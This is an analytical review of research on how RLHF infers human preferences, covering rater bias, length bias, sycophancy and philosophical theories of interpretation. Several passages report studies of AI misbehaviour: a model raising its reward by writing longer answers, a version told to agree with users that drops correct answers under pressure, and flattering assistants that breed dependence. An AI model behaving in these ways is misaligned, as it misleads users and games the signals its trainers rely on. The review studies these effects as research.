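A rater's expectations about the future depend partly on how capable the rater thinks the model is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but a rater who recommends it to a clumsy car may send it over the edge. In their model, raters judge each action by how well it would turn out if the car then drove as they expect.

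Dandekar and colleagues separate the descriptive question of whether raters' beliefs about a system's abilities change their preferences from the normative question of which beliefs raters should hold.

To answer the first, they showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and a second group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. After attention checks, they analysed 46 people in each group, using only the answers given with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crashes preferred caution more than those who had seen the good driving ($p = 0.015$), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

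The participants' written comments suggest that the videos changed what they thought of the car. But a crash might also make people care more about safety, whoever is driving. Showing some raters a crash by an unrelated car would help separate the two effects, since it should leave their opinion of this car's driving unchanged. The experiment was also about cars, and people who rate chatbots may think less about what the system will do next.

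On the second question, they argue that raters should hold the beliefs that lead training to produce the best policy it can from the available comparisons. Raters should therefore not assume that the trained system will act perfectly if it won't. In a simplified setting, they prove that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$, the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in total reward, where $\gamma$ is the weight on the next period.

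They also simulated raters who advised an agent that sometimes acted at random on a grid with cliffs. When the agent acted at random half the time, raters who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, against −8.5 for raters who thought it never did. But when the agent acted at random a tenth of the time, raters who knew this did worse, with an average return of 1.5 against 3.1.

This "should" means that certain beliefs would help the car earn more reward under a given reward function. It doesn't depend on a judgement about what people ought to want, so people who disagree about speed and safety could both use it. The resulting advice is to tell raters about the system's known limitations, or to show them its latest behaviour between rounds of comparison. Even if this information is accurate, the choice of what to show could affect the ratings. For example, a company that picked its most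 alarming clips could get more cautious ratings.

### Giving less weight to suspect choices

Raters can also make mistakes unrelated to the model's abilities. In a well-known problem by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

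Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give such choices less influence. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that the rater's chosen answer reflects a bias, and the program sets the coefficient for that comparison to

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-k(\theta - D)\big)}.$$

The coefficient falls towards 0 as $D$ rises above the threshold $\theta$, and $k$ controls how sharply. Suppose three raters give the biased answer about Linda and one gives the correct answer. With any fixed coefficient, the biased answer wins three to one, because changing the coefficient only rescales the scores. If each biased choice instead gets a coefficient of 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.9, then starting from equal scores, the biased choices have a combined weight of 0.3 against 0.9, and the correct answer comes out ahead.

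Horter and colleagues used simulated raters rather than people, and had them choose the biased answer three times out of four on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 biases. A language model trained on these choices with a fixed coefficient answered correctly about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 67.6 per cent when trained with the adjusted coefficients and 42.4 per cent before any of this training. The improvement depended on whether the judging model could detect the bias. Where its accuracy was above 85 per cent, the adjusted coefficients raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed coefficient, but where it was below 55 per cent the share barely rose.

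Horter and colleagues took the correct answers from the datasets, both to tune the method and to score its results. This is reasonable for the Linda problem, because anyone who accepts arithmetic must accept the correction. But they also list loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting among the biases that may distort raters' preferences. Using a judging model to mark down a rater for preferring a cautious investment plan would mean deciding how much the rater's dislike of losses should count. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret people only where long-running experiments have shown that human choices are less rational. But experiments showing that people weigh losses heavily don't establish that they are wrong to do so.

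### Longer answers

Raters also tend to choose the longer answer, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports from several collections of comparisons. The difference in length can be small. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But according to *Reward Bias Substitution*, training can greatly amplify a slight preference for length. If the reward model gives a little credit for every extra sentence, a language model can keep raising its reward by writing more.

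Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, measured how length affects which legal documents practising lawyers prefer. They had a language model write documents to three standards, the highest being "excellent". The excellent documents were nearly always longer, and in one set of 300 comparisons the lawyers preferred them 70.3 per cent of the time. The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones. When the same 12 lawyers compared the pairs again, they preferred the excellent documents only 43.7 per cent of the time.

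Suppose that being longer helped the excellent documents in the first round exactly as much as being shorter hurt them in the second. If $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ the effect of everything else,

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437,$$

so $L$ is 13.3 percentage points and $Q$ is 7. About two thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage therefore went with their length.

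An engineer could subtract $L$, so that an excellent document would beat a weaker one of the same length 57 per cent of the time. Measuring $L$ required no view about how long a legal document should be, but to justify subtracting it, the engineer must assume that the lawyers don't really want longer documents or shouldn't get them. Yang and colleagues stress that their figures do not separate a bias towards length from real differences in quality, since a longer document may contain more useful analysis. For example, a lawyer might reasonably pick the longer memo because it covers another risk.

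Some of the effect may still be error. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare language models, warns that some users may judge answers by length, tone or formatting instead of reading both carefully. Researchers could pad one memo with repeated paragraphs and see whether lawyers who prefer it change their minds when told about the repetition. Lawyers who did would have misunderstood what they were choosing, much like Norma with her yellow box.

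There is also evidence that raters sometimes want the extra length. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two ways of removing the effect of length from reward models. Both made the models worse at predicting raters' choices overall and more than doubled their failures on requests where raters favour the longer answer. A company that kept answers short anyway, to save its users time, would be making that choice for them.

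*Same Words, Different Judgments* found that length had less influence on raters who listened to the answers than on those who read them. Perhaps readers skim and reward answers that look thorough, or perhaps long answers are more tedious to hear. A reward model trained on one group's ratings would score answers differently from a model trained on the other's, and we cannot tell from the ratings which scores to follow.

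### Confidence, agreement and warmth

*compar:IA* also warns that people may favour more confident answers even when the information is no better, and that this effect is hard to separate from what users genuinely prefer. At least on factual questions, it is easier to check whether an answer's confidence is justified than whether its length is. If a chatbot says it is certain but is right only 60 per cent of the time, its tone misleads people even if they like it.

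Comparisons of medical answers can be checked in a similar way. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the clinical answers that won comparisons were longer, and that winning was associated with worse scores on safety-critical criteria. Someone had to choose those criteria, but people with very different ideas of a good life can agree that medical advice shouldn't injure the patient.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model several sets of instructions. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, another was told to agree with the user even if that made it less accurate, and a third had no special instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The version told to be accurate ended up right 81.9 per cent of the time, the one without special instructions 59.6 per cent and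 the one told to agree 8.7 per cent.

About 400 people then used these versions, or a mildly agreeable one, to discuss political topics or get feedback on their emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, though the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably. They never saw the factual test, and they may have objected more to the accurate version's manner than to its accuracy.

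People's preference for flattery has limits. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the agreeable versions and the one without instructions, which was already fairly agreeable. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as answers went from critical to moderately supportive, but fell when the support became excessive.

When a chatbot abandons a correct answer because the user objects, we can call the user's approval of the new answer a mistake without judging what the user ought to want. The user approves because they think the new answer is right, and most people who ask a factual question would stop approving of it if they learned it was wrong.

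A preference for warmth is different, because it does not seem to come from mistaking comfort for good advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked to a flattering assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, and chose which to continue with. The flattering one received 54.6 per cent of the votes. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. An engineer who discounted their choice would have to argue that being challenged is better for them.

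People's general statements about what they want do not settle the matter either. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people who described what they wanted from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. These statements may conflict with their ratings, as Norma's plan to eat salad conflicts with her choice of pizza, and we cannot assume that the survey is the better guide to their preferences. Or there may be no conflict, since people can want honest answers without enjoying them.

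Some consequences of flattery can still be measured. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated flattering answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted the model more. Naveed and Fain also cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering answers about personal conflicts made users surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. A man who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister may not foresee these effects, and telling him about them might change which answer he prefers. If he knows and still prefers the flattering answer, he has no factual error left to correct, though his sister may have good reason to wish he had chosen differently.

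## How people and language models read other people's preferences

Friends of the man who quarrelled with his sister could probably say what he wants, such as an apology from her or an end to the quarrel. People make such inferences all the time without an explicit theory of choice, and they often agree. This suggests a way around the impossibility theorem. Inferring preferences requires assumptions that behaviour cannot supply, but these might be the ones people already make about one another, which psychologists can study by experiment. An analyst who used them could claim to rely on a fact about how people interpret one another rather than a view of what anyone ought to want.

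### Ranking 47 choices

If Alice picks the only boxed lunch that contains an aubergine sandwich, she probably likes aubergine. If that box is also the only one with a cookie, the evidence is weaker, because she may have wanted the cookie. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether people draw such conclusions by working backwards from a model of choice. They gave 85 students cards showing 47 choices. About half the students saw choices between bags of sweets. Every chosen bag contained a sweet called X, and the students ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked X. The other students saw choices between sets of electric shocks, and ranked them by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X.

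The researchers compared these rankings with a calculation based on the noisy-choice model. It assumes that a bag is worth the sum of its sweets, and applies Bayes's rule,

$$P(u \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(c)},$$

where $u$ lists the values of the sweets and $c$ is the observed choice. The denominator is the probability of the choice averaged over all possible tastes. It is high when someone takes four sweets over one, so that choice reveals little. In a simplified version, each sweet is worth 1 with a probability of 60 per cent and 2 otherwise, which gives X an expected value of 1.40 before anyone chooses:

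| Chosen bag | Rejected bags | Expected value of X after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| X and A | X and B | 1.40 |
| X and A | B | 1.45 |
| X | A | 1.51 |
| X | A, B | 1.56 |

The full calculation ranked the choices in nearly the same order as the students did, with a rank correlation (1 for identical orders) of 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. Replacing the noisy-choice formula with one based on a normal distribution made almost no difference, so the result is better evidence for working backwards from some model of choice than for this particular formula. The students agreed with one another less about shocks than about sweets. Simpler rules fitted to each student, using a single feature of the choices such as the number of rejected options, described 21 of the 39 students in the shock group better than the model did. The best feature varied from student to student.

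A model of perfect choosers predicts nearly the same order, so these rankings do not show whether observers expect other people to make errors. Jern and colleagues therefore asked 30 other people to compare pairs of choices on which the two models disagree. In one pair, someone makes a choice once and someone else makes the same choice repeatedly. The repetition adds evidence about what a person likes only if people do not always take what they like best. Under the noisy model, in the simplified version, a second choice of X over A raises the expected value of X from 1.51 to 1.61. In all eight comparisons, participants leaned the way the noisy model predicted, so they did not expect others to be perfect maximisers.

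This generalisation describes observers and implies nothing about which sweets are worth liking. But the experiment left out much of what people bring to real cases. The participants knew nothing about the sweets, whereas most people expect others to prefer cookies to aubergine. Such expectations may come from the observer's own tastes. Jern and colleagues cite Orhun and Urminsky, who found that people's attitudes to political candidates influenced their guesses about the attitudes of others, even those who had voted differently. The cards also listed every option, and *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that standard tests skip the step of working out which alternatives a person had in mind. The choosers were hypothetical, like the diners in Evans and colleagues' experiments, so nobody could check whether the observers were right.

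### Asking a language model instead

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so an engineer might hope to use them to easily find out how people read other people's preferences. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, gave several models the same 47 choices, two at a time. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the students' for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. Its correlations with the noisy-choice calculation were lower, at 0.95 and 0.68, and it tended to differ from the calculation in the same ways people did.

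GPT-4o did much worse at predicting what people actually do. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 choices between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. They compared GPT-4o's predictions, and people's real choices, with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. The predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, while people's choices had a correlation of only 0.48. The correlation between the predictions and the choices was 0.61. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers came closer to what humans had done than its predictions for humans did.

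Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share a human tendency to think other people more rational than they are. They describe the earlier study as finding that people credit others with almost perfect rationality, which is hard to reconcile with its last experiment. The 47 choices cannot establish this either, because perfect and noisy choosers look so similar there. A 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which Liu and colleagues also cite, provides better evidence: it found that people underestimate both how cautious and how reckless others are about gambles. Even this is evidence about attitudes to risk more than about rationality, because the man who refuses the coin toss may just hate losing. An assistant that expected everyone to choose by average payoff could wrongly infer that he dislikes this particular friend's bets.

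The evidence on newer models is less direct. Several researchers have used the "beauty contest", a game in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is closest to a fraction of the average, usually two thirds. If everyone reasoned perfectly and expected the same of others, they would all pick 0, but most people pick something higher. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Study* (2026), models often lose because they overestimate how logically their opponents will play. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models tested.

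*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a wide range of human behaviour. The best won only 17 per cent of their beauty-contest games against recorded human players, though a model can lose for many reasons. The more important result for preference inference is that the leading general-purpose models' predictions varied only 53 to 70 per cent as much as people's real answers. A program that relied on such predictions would tend to treat people with unusual preferences as more typical than they are.

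Agreement with people is also weak evidence that a model reaches its conclusions as people do, a point *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) makes about choices in general. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and another model that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were equal in value and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That preference gave no reason to favour Tenits, since 12 is more than 11, but the models then favoured Tenits in their own choices. However, the instructions also said that people treat the currencies differently, so a human reader might have favoured Tenits too.

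A more promising approach uses language models to suggest which wants are worth considering. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes earlier in the alphabet, but nothing in an ordinary reward model favours the first explanation. In the paper, a language model wrote reasons for many choices and condensed them into a few dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for films. A program then explained each person's choices using only those dimensions.

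In two experiments with about 450 people each, this predicted choices the program had not been given better than using the same number of arbitrary dimensions did. Accuracy improved further when participants could correct what the program had inferred about them. The borrowed assumption therefore has evidence behind it, and the people it is applied to can object to it. The program is still likely to misread someone whose reason is not on the list, and that person may find no statement on the screen to correct.

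### Regret, stated values and stories

Armstrong wants machines to learn more from people than a list of likely motives. In *Normative assumptions*, he asks how people judge that someone has acted against their own wishes, and one of his answers is regret. "I shouldn't have done that" suggests that the speaker wanted something else, and "Why didn't I stop to think?" suggests a fault in the planner.

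In one of Armstrong's examples, a person receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy with the sword or unhappy with the phone. If expressions of regret are truthful, this person wanted the sword. That assumption doesn't rule out a person who was trying to hide a love of swords and failed because they do everything badly. Armstrong would check whether they also try to get swords when they can. If their actions regularly match their words, a failed attempt at lying is a needlessly complicated explanation.

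Expressions of regret or satisfaction are not always reliable evidence of preferences. People may praise a present they dislike because the aunt who bought it is in the room, and someone who regrets every choice reveals nothing about a particular choice by regretting it. An analyst can allow for such cases, but only by making further assumptions about people. Armstrong concedes that if the rule for interpreting regret depends on context in a complicated enough way, it again becomes difficult to separate values from biases.

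Asking people directly about their values has a similar problem, because they lie, forget and contradict themselves. One could train a program to recognise unreliable answers, but somebody has to label the examples, and those labels are human answers too. If other people do the labelling, their biases determine which of a person's answers count.

Armstrong's last candidates are emotions and the stories people tell about themselves. In these stories, people have a few large motives, such as joy, shame or honour, and small isolated preferences are quirks they could lose without changing much. He thinks this explains why everyone calls anchoring a bias. Hearing a random number in a quiet classroom involves none of the large motives, whereas a buyer insulted by the seller in public has his pride at stake. On this view, "rationality is mainly a theory about what doesn't matter", together with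 some logic. Armstrong proposes that people first choose the main emotions and stories, then teach a program to recognise them, and only then let it interpret what people say.

The claim that people tell such stories is factual, but using the stories to decide which wants to satisfy is a further step. Suppose a man always sits facing the door and can't connect this habit with anything else in his life. His friends would call it a quirk, and they may be right that he could easily give it up, which he could test by trying for a week. But if he can't give it up, his inability to connect it with the rest of his life is no reason to seat him facing another way. Armstrong accepts that people's stories are inconsistent, and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently.

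### Is a preference a fact or an interpretation?

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that "this person has these preferences" expresses a stance, a way of interpreting the person that we choose for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works well for a chess computer, regardless of how the computer works internally.

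Dennett wants to predict behaviour, while Armstrong wants to find out which preferences to satisfy. Armstrong thinks evolution gave humans an "empathy machine" that makes one way of separating people's wants from their errors feel natural. An angry Thor is a simple explanation of thunder to someone with this machinery, but electromagnetism is far simpler for a machine that would first have to define anger. Armstrong concludes that a machine could predict us perfectly and classify us as fully rational without being wrong.

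A commenter called Veedrac objects that Veedrac's own preference for a happy life over one of pure agony is a fact, and that anyone who denies it is mistaken. Veedrac compares preferences to temperature. The numbers on a thermometer depend on the scale, and a scale can run backwards, but some things are still hotter than others. If the comparison holds, the existence of many possible reward functions shows only that a preference can be written down in many ways.

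The objection is convincing about agony, because agony is an experience as well as a pattern of behaviour. A machine that interpreted someone's screaming as a successful pursuit of pain would miss what that person feels. The comparison with agony is less helpful for the woman who cannot rank music against law, or for Norma, who ranks pizza and salad differently at different times of day. We may know everything either woman feels and still have to choose which feeling to call her preference. Dennett himself takes a middle position in *Real Patterns* (1991). He thinks the patterns we see from the intentional stance are real, but allows that two interpreters could find different patterns in the same person, with no further fact to determine which interpreter is right.

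### The principle of charity

Dennett instructs us to work out what someone *ought* to believe and want. Other philosophers had already argued that nobody can attribute wants without such a standard. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language and must work out their meanings, beliefs and wants together. The interpreter must start by assuming that the speakers are mostly right and mostly coherent. This is called the principle of charity. In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson says that we look for a theory on which a person is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", judged by our own standards.

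If a woman takes an umbrella whenever the sky is dark, we infer that she expects rain and wants to stay dry, because this belief and this want together explain what she does. Her behaviour would also make sense if she wanted to get wet and thought umbrellas leak. To prefer the first explanation, we have to assume that she is reasonably good at forming beliefs and acting on them. This assumption is a standard of rationality but, like expected utility theory, it doesn't specify what she should want.

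Requiring someone's attitudes to fit together excludes very little. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and asks what Karl believes and wants. One of his principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another is that we should interpret Karl as wanting what he ought to want, which for us means roughly what we would want in his place. Lewis later gave an example of what the second principle is for. Someone who takes care of himself may want a long life, or he may want a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. Both desires fit everything he does if he was born on a Tuesday.

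An interpreter can often replace Lewis's "ought", which looks like a normative commitment, with an expectation about human beings. We could convince the man that his birth certificate is wrong and he was born on a Monday, then see whether he starts counting weeks. Nobody expects him to, and the reason is more our long experience with people than disapproval of the desire. This expectation is not completely independent evidence, since we learned what other people want by interpreting them too. Still, people who disagree about how to live can share it.

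Without some such limit, even the rules of consistency rule nothing out, as the philosopher John Broome showed. In his example, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, which bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, so his preferences seem to go in a circle. Maurice replies that staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down the mountains but harmless if he has turned down Rome, so these are two different options and his preferences are consistent. If we always accept such replies, nobody can be inconsistent. A comment on *Normative assumptions* makes the same point about money pumps, in which someone with circular preferences accepts a series of trades that leaves them poorer. Someone who enjoys the trades has merely paid for entertainment.

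We can call Maurice inconsistent only if we say that the difference between the two ways of staying at home doesn't count. We might say so because he doesn't really care about it, which is a factual claim. We could test it by asking him whether he would feel like a coward, and by seeing whether he changes his mind when a snowstorm closes the mountains. Or we might say so because a sensible person wouldn't care about it, and only this second reason requires us to decide what he ought to want. The standard that comes with attributing preferences limits what people may want only very loosely, and in most cases facts about people can settle which differences count.

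The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed in 1973 that we interpret other people by assuming they are like us, rather than assuming they are right. This "principle of humanity" lets us expect familiar mistakes, so it fits the observers who did not expect people to choose perfectly. It also makes the inferred preferences depend on who is interpreting.

### Which self is the real one

Observers' own values clearly affect how they read a person in conflict. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), the psychologists George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked Americans about people who had changed. Participants were more likely to say that a change revealed someone's "true self" if they thought the change was for the better. Liberals and conservatives disagreed about some of the changes, in line with their own moral values.

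One of their stories concerns Mark, an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. In another version, Mark believes that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. People's answers about Mark's true self depended on which side of him they approved of. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that his true self was the side that favoured same-sex relationships, whether that side was a feeling or a belief. If people simply thought that feelings go deeper than beliefs, or the reverse, they would have given the same kind of answer in both versions.

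Everyone reads the same account of what Mark believes and feels, so no fact about his behaviour explains the disagreement. Newman, Julian De Freitas and Knobe (2015) linked the same tendency to judgements about what a person values and whether someone has shown weakness of will. This suggests that the tendency isn't limited to the unusual phrase "true self", although participants might have agreed about what Mark wants. If people call a lapse weakness partly because they disapprove of it, a program that learns about temptation from their labels will treat their disapproval as a fact about psychology. Observers may instead be predicting which side of Mark will win. Researchers could test this by asking liberals and conservatives what Mark will be doing in ten years. If the two groups made the same forecast and still disagreed about his true self, prediction would not explain the difference.

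The tendency to believe that the true self is good is widespread. De Freitas and colleagues (2018) found it among Americans with a low opinion of human nature, and to a similar degree in Russia, Singapore and Colombia. But people who share this belief will still disagree about what Mark wants whenever they disagree about what is good, so an analyst cannot safely borrow it as a shared assumption.

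People's readiness to explain actions by character also varies between cultures. Joan Miller (1984) asked people in Chicago and in Mysore, in southern India, to explain good and bad things that acquaintances had done. American adults mentioned general traits more often than Hindu adults, who more often mentioned duties, relationships and circumstances. Young children in the two places differed little, so the adults had probably learned to explain actions in these ways. In one case, a lawyer took an injured passenger to hospital after a motorcycle accident, then left for court without waiting to hear how the passenger was. Americans tended to call the lawyer irresponsible, while Hindus were more likely to mention his duty to his client.

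A program that learned from the Americans might infer that the lawyer cares little about other people. One that learned from the Hindus would treat the court hearing as a constraint and infer much less about what he wants. More evidence could help here, such as what he does after an accident on a day with no hearing. Later studies suggest the cultural difference is real but limited. Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng (1994) found a similar contrast between American and Chinese newspaper reports of the same murders. But Douglas Krull and colleagues (1999) found that people in China and Taiwan, like Americans, inferred a writer's attitude from an essay even when they knew someone else had chosen its position.

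### Describing a judgement and adopting it

These findings describe how people interpret one another, and a program could learn them without taking sides. It could report that liberals tend to see Mark's true self in his attraction and conservatives in his belief, and both groups could accept the report. If the program then helps Mark to resist the attraction, or to leave his church, it has adopted one group's judgement. Following the majority doesn't avoid this, because the program would then infer that Mark wants something different if he moved to a town with different politics.

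Adopting a judgement is easier to justify when people with opposed values share it and something besides their agreement supports it. Norma's mistake about the yellow box is an easy case because a liberal and a conservative can both look inside the box.

The program could at least ask Mark which side of himself he wants help with. His answer would be an interpretation too. His church or his friends may have influenced it, and he might answer differently next year. But he knows things about his own life that the observers don't, and he has to live with the result.
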